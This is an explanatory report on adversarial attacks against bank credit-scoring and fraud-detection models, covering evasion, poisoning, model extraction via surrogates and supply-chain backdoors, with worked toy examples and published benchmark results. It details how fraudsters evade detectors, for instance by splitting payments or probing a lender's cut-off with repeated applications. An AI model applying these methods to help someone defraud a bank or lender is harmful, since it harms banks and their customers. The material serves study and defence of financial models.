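# Adversarial attacks, API model theft and open-source software risks in financial AI systems

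## Financial AI models and the ways they can be attacked

Banks, lenders and payment companies use machine-learning models, which learn rules from past data, to score loan applicants, stop fraudulent payments, flag possible money laundering and answer customers' questions. Most of these models' outputs have financial consequences, so some people have a reason to manipulate them. An attacker can alter a model's inputs so that it gives the wrong decision, copy the model by sending it queries and recording the answers, or compromise the open-source code and downloadable models that a bank uses to build its systems. Researchers study the first two attacks in adversarial machine learning, a field that developed largely around image recognition. The third belongs as much to ordinary software security as to that field.

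The fullest recent official count of firms using AI is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that answered were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned against comparing these figures directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between rounds. Over 85% of large European banks use AI in some form, according to Starling Insights' account of a February 2026 speech by Pedro Machado of the European Central Bank (ECB).

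Both figures count any use of AI, from a legal department's drafting tool to a model that refuses loans, so they reveal little about how much depends on AI. A better indication is the share of AI systems that firms class as "high materiality", the ones that matter most. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that this share was only about 7% in the same UK survey, down from 16% in 2024, though the absolute number has risen.

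### The models and what they read

A credit-scoring model estimates how likely an applicant is to default. A fraud model scores a card payment or transfer while it is under way, and a high score blocks the payment or sends an alert to an investigator. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) points out that fraud models usually work on aggregated features, which combine many past transactions to capture a customer's habits. The same payment can therefore look normal on one account and suspicious on another. Money-laundering models search longer stretches of account history for patterns, such as funds that arrive and leave again at once, and produce alerts for a person to investigate.

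All three read tables. Each row is an applicant, an account or a transaction, and each column, or feature, holds one fact about it.

Assistants built on language models, by contrast, read free text, so almost any sentence is a valid input. *Generative AI in Financial Institution* (Saha, Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes chatbot pilots at the State Bank of India and Axis Bank that serve customers in several regional languages. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that 55% of surveyed banks already used general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes, including call-centre support and voice assistants.

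The most common method for table-reading models is an older one, decision trees. The ECB and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks in 2025, and *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported that decision-tree models were the main type for both credit scoring and fraud detection, with neural networks used mainly for fraud. The annex, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB, 2025), reports that none of the 13 used generative AI for either task. This is slightly at odds with the EBA's material, which lists the detection and notification of suspicious activity among the common consumer-facing uses of general-purpose AI. The samples differ, however, and the supervisors warn against generalising from their 13 banks.

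A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is monthly income below 2,500? has the applicant missed a payment this year?) that ends in a number. A boosted model adds up the numbers from many small trees, often hundreds, and training fits each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. The method suits financial tables well. Differences in units between columns don't matter, because a tree only checks which side of a cut-off a value falls on. Missing entries can have their own branch. Training also picks up combinations of features, such as high card debt on a low income, without an analyst having to specify them, and it runs quickly on ordinary computers.

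Many attacks designed for neural networks follow the slope of the model's output, but boosted tree models have no slope to follow. Their output stays flat as an input changes, then jumps when the input crosses a cut-off, so an attacker has to search for the jumps instead.

### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Suppose that 100 payments in 100,000 are fraudulent. A model that never raises an alert is right 99.9% of the time but catches no fraud. A model that catches 80 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, or 999 of them, is more useful but less accurate, at about 99.0%. If an attacker made the model miss those 80 frauds as well, its accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

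Recall and precision are more informative. Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, here 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be fraud, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. Lowering the score at which the bank raises an alert increases recall and usually lowers precision. The PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall for every possible alert level. It measures, from 0 to 1, how well the model ranks the rare cases above the ordinary ones, and a perfect ranking scores 1. A PR-AUC means little without knowing how common fraud was in the test data, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of fraud. That share is 0.001 in this example, so a PR-AUC of 0.5 would be a strong result here, but it would be no better than chance on a data set where half the payments were fraudulent.

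### One loan application, from form to decision

Suppose someone applies online for a small personal loan. The application reaches the lender through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send a request to another and get an answer back. The next steps vary by lender, but they typically run as follows.

| Step | What happens | Typical software and suppliers | Attack that enters here |
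|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The applicant enters income, job and loan amount | Website or app, with outside components | Altered inputs |
| API | The entries travel to the lender's server as a structured request | Cloud provider | Repeated queries, to copy the model |
| Data | The server adds the applicant's credit record | Credit bureau, other data vendors | Corrupted data from a supplier |
| Score | The model turns the finished row into a probability of default | In-house model on open-source libraries, or a vendor's model | Compromised library or model file |
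| Threshold | A rule compares the probability with a cut-off | Lender's decision software or an external risk engine | Compromised software |
| Decision | The applicant gets an approval, a refusal or a referral to staff | API again, perhaps with a tool that generates reasons | The answers that a copier collects |

An altered application reaches the model at the time of the decision, while copying the model takes many queries, each passing through the whole system. A compromised library may have been in the system for months before the applicant opened the form.

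In the ECB's sample, staff made credit decisions with the model's support, except for small retail loans, which some banks automated. Staff are therefore least likely to question an altered form when it is for a small retail loan.

Most of the 13 banks built their credit and fraud models in house, but they often used external risk engines, outside data or open-source libraries, and often ran the models on a cloud provider's machines. Some bought a "model-as-a-service", where the vendor hosts the model and the bank sends it queries. The ECB annex includes eight banks' answers on outside dependencies in credit scoring, and three of those banks had not assessed these dependencies.

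In the UK survey, third parties supplied 39% of all reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among high-materiality systems, the share was 53%, up from 35% two years earlier. DIGIT noted that the three largest providers held 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The 39% figure probably understates how much outside code firms use, because a model that a bank builds and counts as its own can still run on libraries maintained by outside developers.

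### A small model to work with

A toy lender makes the attacks easier to follow. Its model reads three features: declared monthly income in thousands, card utilisation (the share of the credit-card limit in use, from 0 to 1) and the number of late payments. It computes

z = 1.0 − 0.5 × income + 2.0 × utilisation + 0.8 × late payments

and converts z into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The lender declines when z is 0 or more, which is the same as a probability of one half or more.

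An applicant with an income of 3, utilisation of 0.6 and one late payment has z = 1.0 − 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.5. The probability is about 0.82, so the lender declines the application. The applicant supplies the income figure, but the other two figures come from a credit bureau's record, which the applicant cannot edit directly.

This model is a logistic regression, the traditional tool of credit scoring. Singh and colleagues remark that it is not yet clear whether the EU's AI Act counts the method as AI. A real lender would use many more features and refuse applicants at a much lower probability of default. Every change in income moves z a little in this toy model, whereas a boosted model's output changes in jumps. The toy model is simple enough that anyone can check its arithmetic by hand.

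### Describing the attacker

Whether a model is vulnerable depends on who is attacking it. Lunghi and colleagues describe attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The declined applicant wants one particular wrong answer, an approval. A fraudster likewise wants the model to pass a payment that it should stop. Other attackers want to cause disruption, for example by triggering so many false alarms that honest customers cannot pay. Others want information about the people in the training data or about the model itself.

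An attacker's knowledge of a model falls between two extremes. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's internals, which for the toy lender are the four numbers in the formula and the cut-off. An attacker with black-box access sees only the answers to queries, though an API that returns "0.82" reveals much more than one that returns "declined". Lunghi and colleagues consider seeing only the decision the most realistic case for many APIs, and they describe attacks that need nothing more. They also warn that the two labels can mislead. An attacker may know that the lender uses a logistic regression on three features without knowing the weights, or may have seen part of the training data without knowing the type of model. Researchers call such cases grey-box.

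Capability covers which inputs the attacker can change, how far, and how many queries the attacker can make. Research papers often assume more capability than real attackers have. A loan applicant can misstate income but cannot easily edit a bureau record, and a dozen applications in a week will look suspicious. A broker who submits forms for hundreds of clients can make far more queries without attracting attention. For card fraud, Lunghi and colleagues outline a crude approach in which a criminal with many stolen cards makes test payments to learn what the model accepts. The bank blocks some of the cards along the way, so the attack is worthwhile only for someone with cards to spare.

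### Four kinds of attack, and how they combine

An evasion attack manipulates the inputs to a trained model without changing the model itself. For example, a loan applicant might get approved by overstating their income, but the model would still assess the next applicant with the same formula. Poisoning alters the training data and so changes what the model learns, which affects every later decision that depends on the change. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's outputs to build a copy, and the original keeps working as before. A supply-chain attack reaches the bank through a component or supplier the bank trusts.

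The last of these is a route of attack and the other three are techniques, so the categories overlap. Saha and colleagues classify data poisoning as a supply-chain attack, which makes sense when the corrupted data come from a public data set or a vendor, but less sense when a fraudster tries to poison a model through their own transactions.

How much a bank should worry about that second case is debatable. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts seventeen types of attack by the stage at which they enter. It places six at the training stage, including records that gradually shift a credit or fraud model's decisions as the bank retrains it. Lunghi and colleagues think poisoning a fraud detector is extremely hard in practice, because outsiders generally cannot reach the training set and would have to inject an enormous number of transactions to make a difference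 among the genuine ones. The workshops partly support this view. None of the 13 banks let a deployed model keep learning by itself, so a poisoned record has no effect until staff next retrain the model. Poisoning a supplier's data set looks more practical for an outsider.

Attackers can also use one kind of attack to prepare another. In a supply-chain attack, someone who tampers with a model before the bank downloads it can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Even months later, an accomplice who knows the trigger can evade the model by including it in an application, which takes little skill. A compromised software package can also prepare an evasion attack if it lets the attacker read the model file, because that turns black-box access into white-box access.

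An attacker can use model extraction to evade a model without breaking into any system. The attacker sends queries, trains a surrogate model on the answers, and then uses the surrogate, whose internal details are all visible, to find which changes to an input would flip the decision. Inputs that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task, a property researchers call transferability, and Zeng and colleagues list attacks of this type against fraud detectors and trading systems. A lender attacked this way sees the queries used to build the surrogate and the final application, but not the failed attempts in between, so limiting suspicious repeat applications does not stop those attempts.

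## What counts as an adversarial input in financial data

The usual definition of an adversarial input comes from image recognition. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes inputs that look almost the same as natural ones but that a neural network classifies wrongly. If someone alters a few pixels in a photograph of a panda and the model classifies it as a gibbon, the model is wrong because the photograph still shows a panda.

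Payments and loan applications poorly fit a definition of adversarial inputs based on imperceptible changes. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a payment whose device field changes from an Android phone to an iPhone. There is no clear way to judge whether that change is perceptible, and a fraudster has no reason to care whether it is.

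A definition for financial data needs other conditions. Let x be the original record and x′ the changed one. Then x′ is an adversarial input if it meets all of these:

- **Decision:** the model gives the attacker's preferred decision on x′ and did not give it on x.
- **Budget:** c(x, x′) ≤ B, where c measures the size or price of the change and B is the most the attacker can manage.
- **Feasibility:** x′ obeys every rule of the data.
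- **Mutability:** x′ and x agree on every field that the attacker cannot change, unless a rule recalculates that field from others.

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) instead defines the problem as a search for the smallest change that flips the answer while satisfying a list of inequalities. Both versions give the same set of possible targets, because an attack within budget exists exactly when the smallest feasible change requires B or less.

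Whether an altered loan application counts as adversarial depends on the lender's own cut-off. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) attacked a loan model that rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192. The standard attack software stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.5, so it reported success on applications that the model still rejected. None of its attacks worked until the researchers gave it the real cut-off.

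### Following the slope

With white-box access to a neural network or a logistic regression, an attacker can calculate which way to move each field. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each field increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every field by the same amount, ε.

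The toy lender's declined applicant has an income of 3, utilisation of 0.6, one late payment and z = 1.5. If the applicant really would default, raising the loss means lowering z. The slopes of z are −0.5 for income, 2.0 for utilisation and 0.8 for late payments, so FGSM raises income and lowers the other two. Each unit of ε lowers z by 0.5 + 2.0 + 0.8 = 3.3, so an ε of about 0.45 brings z to 0. The new record has an income of 3.45, utilisation of 0.15 and 0.55 of a late payment.

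The arithmetic is right, and for a logistic regression no other change of at most ε per field lowers z further, because the slopes are constant. But the number of late payments must be a whole number, not 0.55. If the lender's software rounds it to 1, z goes back up to 0.36 and the lender declines the application again.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why tiny changes can fool image models. Small changes add up, so their effect on the output grows with the number of fields. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. A loan applicant controls perhaps six of a few dozen fields. With far fewer changes to add up, a successful change will often have to be large in at least one field.

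In a neural network the slopes change from place to place, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every field by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any field that is now more than ε from its original value. This is the projection.
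5. Repeat from step 2.

Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has become a standard test. Their evidence comes from images, where any combination of pixel values is allowed. It may not carry over to financial records, where rules about which values are valid break up the space that the attack searches.

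### Models without a slope

Neither method works directly on boosted trees, because there is no slope to follow. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so the input doesn't change. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that this can make trees look more robust than they are. A test report that shows no successful gradient attacks on a tree model therefore doesn't measure the model's robustness.

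An attacker who has the trees can search them directly. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turns each cut-off question into a yes-or-no variable and uses an optimisation program to find the smallest change to the input that flips the decision. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, but the program ran in acceptable time on common models. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents a search that can run thousands of times faster but doesn't guarantee the smallest change. Any input ends in one leaf of each tree, and the search moves between combinations of leaves that differ in a single tree, looking for one that flips the decision with a smaller change to the input.

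An attacker who can't see the model's trees has to send queries. If the API returns a score, the attacker can try random changes and keep those that move the score in the desired direction. Square Attack, which *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) uses on tree models, works this way. If the API returns only the decision, small changes usually reveal nothing because the decision stays the same. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) instead measures how far the input must move in a chosen direction before the decision flips. The attacker finds this distance by repeated trials, then adjusts the direction to shorten it. Unlike the decision, the distance usually changes smoothly with the direction.

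An applicant to the toy lender could declare an income of 9 and get approved, then try 6 and get declined, then try 7.5, and so on. Each trial is an application that the lender can count. Kireev and colleagues report that their search needs thousands of model evaluations for a single record, which is one reason an attacker might prefer to work on a surrogate.

### Keeping the record feasible

Financial data must follow rules that images do not. An amount cannot be negative, and a count must be a whole number. Models usually store a category as a group of columns, one for each option, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others (one-hot encoding). A gradient attack can break this format by producing, for example, a card that is 0.7 Visa and 0.4 Mastercard. Fields must also be consistent with each other. The number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts, and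 a loan's instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term. When Cartella and colleagues ran one query-based attack without enforcing such rules, 87% of the values it produced were impossible.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, discourage impossible records by building the rules into what the attack maximises, so that breaking a rule counts against a candidate. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) adds a repair after each step, which recomputes any field that the other fields determine. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit models, combine repair with a limit on which fields the attacker can touch. Their update is, in slightly simplified notation:

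x(t+1) = Π_G( Proj_ε( x(t) + m ⊙ Δ(t) ) )

Δ(t) is the step the attack proposes. The mutability mask m holds a 1 for each field the attacker can change and a 0 for every other field. The operator ⊙ multiplies m and Δ(t) field by field, so a 0 cancels the step for that field. Proj_ε pulls the record back within the budget, as in PGD. Π_G then repairs violations of the rules it covers.

For loans, the repair uses the standard formula

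instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14. Suppose an attack step lowers the amount to 9,500 and the instalment to 300. The formula gives 315.54 for that amount, so the repair overwrites the 300, and the next step starts from a loan that could exist. The borrower can still reduce the instalment, but only by asking for a different loan.

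An alternative is to run the attack without constraints and discard the invalid records at the end. In the benchmark's tests on Lending Club data (loan records from a US peer-to-peer lender), this produced hundreds of times fewer successful attacks than masking and repair, so it can make a vulnerable model look safe.

Because the repair step Π_G comes last, a recomputed instalment can end up slightly outside the budget. Repair causes a bigger problem for categories, because it sets the largest column in a group to 1 and the rest to 0. If the columns hold only 0 or 1 and the budget is 0.1, as in the benchmark's main tests, the original category never falls below 0.9 and no other rises above 0.1. The repair therefore always restores the original category, which makes every category immutable.

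### Who can change what

Researchers disagree about which features an applicant can change, even for similar loans. Zeng, Bi and colleagues let a borrower influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term, but not credit-bureau records. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, also use Lending Club data and let the applicant change income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. Kireev and colleagues, working with home-loan applications, treat 28 of 33 features as changeable at some price, including scores from outside credit agencies.

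Much of the disagreement is about what "change" means. Applicants cannot edit the utilisation figure in a bureau's file, but anyone with cash can lower it by paying down a card and waiting for the bureau to update the file. It is therefore reasonable to treat utilisation as indirectly mutable in the toy model. The late payment has already happened, so its value stays at 1.

| Route | Income | Utilisation | Late payments | z |
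|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Raise income alone | 6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower utilisation alone | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Lower utilisation, then raise income | 3.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lender declines at z = 0, so the applicant must go very slightly past the boundary. Changing income alone would mean doubling the declared figure. Paying off the card lowers z by 1.2, to 0.3, which is not enough, and utilisation cannot go below zero. Declaring another 0.6 of income, or 600 a month, removes the remaining 0.3. FGSM with a mask of (1, 1, 0) and ε = 0.6 produces the same record in one step.

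### What the budget should measure

Which of the two successful routes is the smaller attack depends on the measure. The income route alters fewer fields, one against two. The combined route has the smaller maximum change to any field, 0.6 against 3, which is the measure FGSM and PGD usually limit. *CaFA* (2025) notes that studies of tabular attacks use both measures, along with several others.

The largest-change measure also depends on units. If the lender recorded income in hundreds, the 0.6 would become 6. Researchers therefore rescale the fields first, but the choice of scale matters as much as the choice of ε. Niewzwaag and colleagues scale each numeric field to between 0 and 1 and allow a change of 0.1. The highest annual income in their data before cleaning was about $8.7 million. If cleaning left that record in, a change of 0.1 would let an applicant add $870,000 to their annual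 income, though the median is $64,000. Zeng, Bi and colleagues also use 0.1, but they divide numeric fields by their standard deviation, so the limit for the same incomes would be about $6,000. They describe their budget as a stress test, not a substitute for a model of what attacks cost.

Kireev and colleagues argue that the main limit on an attacker's changes should be their total cost, found by giving each change a price and adding the prices up. For online payments, they assume that disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email domain $0.20 and a different type of payment card $20, based on prices in illicit online markets. For home loans, a new phone number costs $10, temporarily transferring a car to another owner $100 and a forged diploma $1,000.

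This scheme puts a price even on changing a bureau score, through credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good record shares their credit with a stranger for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves a score halfway to the maximum of 1, so raising a score from x to x′ takes log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′)) deals. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, which no ordinary distance measure would capture. A mutability mask is a crude version of the same idea because it treats some fields as impossible to change, which is equivalent to giving them an infinite price.

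They also define an attack's utility as the attacker's gain minus the cost. A $20 card is worth buying to get a $2,000 payment through, but not a $15 one. This seems closer to how a fraudster would decide than any limit on distance, but it depends on prices that the researchers chose for hypothetical scenarios, and some are doubtful. They assume that each extra $1 of stated income costs the attacker $1, although typing a larger number on a form is free. They count the full loan amount as the gain, which is right for someone who will never repay but overstates the benefit to an ordinary borrower who wants a slightly too large loan. They point out that a defender only needs a lower bound on the attacker's costs, but for an unverified income field that bound is close to zero.

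The risk of getting caught is mainly what deters applicants from giving a false income. Kireev and colleagues say that an attacker could deduct the expected loss from getting caught when calculating the gain, but they leave this out of their experiments. Cartella and colleagues include a rough version. They assume that human reviewers check 10 of the 20 fields on a loan application, and they use a distance measure that penalizes changes to those fields. The penalty is lowest for fields that matter to the model and that reviewers ignore. With this measure, one attack altered 214 checked fields across its successful applications, down from 592. Cartella and colleagues guessed which fields reviewers check, which a lender would know much better.

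For the toy applicant, the combined route might mean paying 3,000 in cash to clear a card with a limit of 5,000, then overstating income by a fifth. The income route needs no cash, but doubling the stated salary is more likely to prompt a request for payslips. A lender that checks payslips has reason to worry about the combined route, while one that checks nothing should expect the income route. Distance in feature space does not account for these checks, but it is useful for comparing models under identical conditions, which is how most published tests use it.

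### Gaming and improvement

Suppose one applicant earns 3 but declares slightly more than 6, while another with the same starting record finds a job that pays slightly more than 6. Their new records are identical, so both meet the definition if the budget is large enough, and the definition counts a real pay rise as an attack.

One response, from Kireev and colleagues, is to drop the requirement that the true answer stay the same, because any change that is feasible, affordable and successful threatens the defender. This makes sense for stolen cards, because a fraudulent payment is still fraudulent when the thief changes devices. It works less well in lending, because a model that ignores changes in income is safe from applicants who lie about their income but also rejects people who can now afford the loan.

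Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the cases by what happens to the outcome that the lender is trying to predict. Gaming changes the prediction and leaves the true outcome as it was, whereas improvement changes both. They measure a decision rule by the average change in the true outcome once people have responded to it:

I(f) = E[Y after responding to f] − E[Y before]

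Under this definition, with Y as repayment, the rule f encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule that led nine applicants to lie and one to find better work would still count as encouraging improvement.

An applicant who pays off a credit card the day before applying is harder to classify. Every field in the record is true. If the money came from a friend who wants it back next week, the applicant owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay, so the payment is gaming. If it came from savings and the card stays clear, the lower interest bill may make default less likely. The lender's record is the same in both cases. The classification also depends on whether high utilisation causes default or is only a symptom of money trouble. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that reward improvement is at least as hard as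 working out such causes in general.

Papers in this field, known as strategic classification, make very different assumptions about whether changing a feature changes the true outcome. The classical assumption, as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes it, is that it never does, so every response is gaming. That paper instead assumes that the observed link between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. The applicant with the friend's money would then be as safe as someone who never used the card. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) allows some features to affect the outcome and others only to correlate with it. This is the most plausible of the three assumptions for credit, but the lender has to know which features affect the outcome.

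*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier result that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is easier than every way of gaming the rule. Typing a 6 is easier than earning it, so the toy lender's rule fails unless someone checks the figure.

Scholars also disagree about whether gaming is wrong. Miller and colleagues define it from the decision-maker's point of view, but acknowledge that others see it as a legitimate way for people to exercise some control over decisions about them. An applicant who pays off a credit card before applying has broken no rule, and it would be odd to group them with someone who forges a payslip.

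A fraudster who splits a stolen $2,000 payment into ten of $200 raises a different problem. All ten are clearly fraudulent, but there is no single x′ to compare with x, and each small payment is an accurate record of itself. The definition therefore has to cover a series of records whose amounts add up to the original. The bank recalculates totals such as spending in the past day after each payment, so the model's features for the tenth payment already include the other nine. The fraudster controls these totals through the amounts and timing of the payments. Success is also a matter of degree, because if the bank blocks the seventh payment, the fraudster still has $1,200 from the first six.

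## How well adversarial inputs work against credit and fraud models

### Early tests on bank data

Researchers began testing these attacks on real banking records around 2020. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) used two datasets from one banking group, covering 2012–13 and 2014–15, with about a million online transfers in total. The records contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers added synthetic frauds designed with bank experts.

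In the simulated attack, a criminal has taken over a customer's online banking through malware or phishing and can see a month of past transfers. The criminal trains a surrogate fraud detector on other bank data, generates possible transfers with different amounts and times, and sends only those the surrogate doesn't flag. The criminal has to work with whole transfers because they can't directly set aggregated features such as the average amount over the past week.

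The study compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. A black-box attacker knew nothing about the detector and had either an old data set or the detector's own training data. A grey-box attacker had only the old data but knew how the bank computed its features. A white-box attacker knew everything. The paper's summary gives evasion rates (the share of attempted frauds that pass undetected) of 60% to 100%, but the detailed results go as low as 45%.

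For the black-box attacker with old data, the table compares these rates with the share of frauds each detector missed when nobody was trying to evade it. Without that baseline, the rates are hard to interpret. The ranges cover three strategies for each victim: twenty transfers of €2,500, ten of €10,000, or five of €15,000.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasion rate under attack | Thefts detected, per victim |
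|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 3.8% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 6.4% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (retrained on analysts' feedback) | 10.3% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer (in use at the bank) | 88.5% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The attack did the most damage to detectors that had worked well. The random forest went from missing about 4% of frauds to missing about 60%. Banksealer was already missing nearly nine in ten frauds before the attack, so its high evasion rate is weak evidence of how well the attack works. The researchers had run Banksealer with the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, which mainly flagged transfers from foreign countries.

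A 60% evasion rate is also less useful to a thief than it sounds, because one alert can expose the whole theft. Using the random forest, the bank would have detected the theft for at least 68% of victims.

The white-box attacker evaded every detector 100% of the time because its surrogate was an exact copy of the detector, so it never sent a transfer that the detector would flag. But it also sent fewer transfers. With the €15,000 strategy against the random forest, it sent only 32% of the planned transfers and stole €7.7 million, slightly less than the black-box attacker's €8.1 million. The grey-box attacker's partial knowledge also made little difference. It evaded the neural network 85–93% of the time, compared with 85–89% for the black-box attacker.

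In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) attacked neural networks that process a customer's purchases in order. A customer cannot change old purchases but can make new ones, so the more realistic attacks add purchases to the end of the history. The attacker chooses these purchases using a surrogate model trained on a separate part of the data.

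Only one of the study's four tasks was predicting credit default. Two were predicting customers' ages, in different data sets, and the fourth was predicting whether customers would leave the bank. Few people have a reason to manipulate predictions of either kind. On the default task, adding six purchases to customers' histories, which averaged 268 purchases, changed the model's answer for 56% of customers. That share fell to 36% when the surrogate and the target were different types of neural network. The added purchases could probably be cheap, because the amount spent made little difference in a test on one of the age models.

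Two defences stopped most of the attacks. Adding about 15,000 altered histories to the training data made one of the age models resistant to most attacks. The researchers also trained a separate detector to tell altered histories from real ones. On the default task, it was about 99% accurate or better against appended purchases, but half of the histories in that test were altered. If one customer in 10,000 were an attacker, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about a hundred false alarms for every real attack.

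One attack, Sampling Fool, survived both defences. It replaces purchases with others that are likely under a language model trained on transaction histories, and on the default task the detector did worse than chance against it. But the attack requires changing past purchases, and it altered only 22% of default predictions. When Fursov and colleagues adapted it to append purchases instead, the detector caught it almost every time.

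### Putting the rules inside the attack

FraudBench, which Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026, measures how much such results depend on how researchers handle the rules of financial data. It uses four public data sets: Lending Club loans, IEEE-CIS online payments, anonymised CCFD card payments, and simulated Sparkov card payments. It tests a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the outputs of these two models and a logistic regression.

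The main experiment runs a version of PGD against the neural network under four protocols. The first has no constraints, the second discards invalid records after the attack, the third repairs records during the attack, and the fourth adds a mutability mask. The table gives the average number, over three runs, of successful attacks that obeyed the data's rules.

| Data set | Test records (approx.) | No constraints, or filtered afterwards | Repair during the attack | Repair and mask |
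|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 26,800 | 3.7 | 2,071 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 11,800 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 25,900 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| CCFD | 5,700 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

On Lending Club data, filtering out altered records that broke the dataset's rules left only about four successful attacks. When the attack was designed to follow those rules, it changed the model's decision on more than a tenth of the test records, with the same limit on the size of the changes.

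Restricting the attacker with the mask raised the number of changed decisions with valid records from 2,071 to 2,832. The total number of changed decisions was about 2,830 in both cases, but without the mask about a quarter of the altered records were invalid. The repair step enforced the instalment formula but not every other rule, such as the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. The mask probably prevented those violations by freezing the fields involved.

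The attack also reduced the neural network's PR-AUC on Lending Club data from 0.308 to 0.105, with or without the repair and mask. About 20% of these loans defaulted, so a random ranking would score roughly 0.2. The attacked model therefore ranked borrowers worse than chance.

Neither figure directly measures bad loans. FraudBench counts any changed decision as a success, even if the attack made a good borrower look risky. A lender would need to know how many likely defaulters gained approval.

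### Why Lending Club and IEEE-CIS differ

The mask had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS, where it cut the number of successful attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. The PR-AUC under attack was 0.412, close to the model's 0.433 on unaltered payments.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields the model relies on. On Lending Club data, changing only the fields that borrowers can influence flipped as many decisions as changing every field. The 392 original columns in the IEEE-CIS data include internal risk features that a fraudster cannot edit, and much of the useful information seems to be in those features.

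The 4.3 figure is probably too low for a well-equipped fraudster. The researchers describe their IEEE-CIS mask as conservative, and at this budget the repair step also restores every category to its original value. The simulated attacker therefore cannot switch to another type of card, which is easy for a criminal who has several. The Lending Club result may instead be too high, because the mask lets borrowers change their income, which a lender that checks payslips would limit. Both results depend on particular assumptions about the attacker, which a bank would have to replace with its own.

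### Boosted trees and the tested defences

Because gradient attacks do not work on XGBoost, FraudBench compares the model types with Square Attack. On Lending Club data, the unconstrained attack changed 290 of XGBoost's decisions and 2,797 of the neural network's. On IEEE-CIS, XGBoost had the lowest PR-AUC of the three models at 0.037, and the neural network scored 0.109. XGBoost's score was about the level of a random ranking. But with invalid records removed, XGBoost ranked first and the neural network last.

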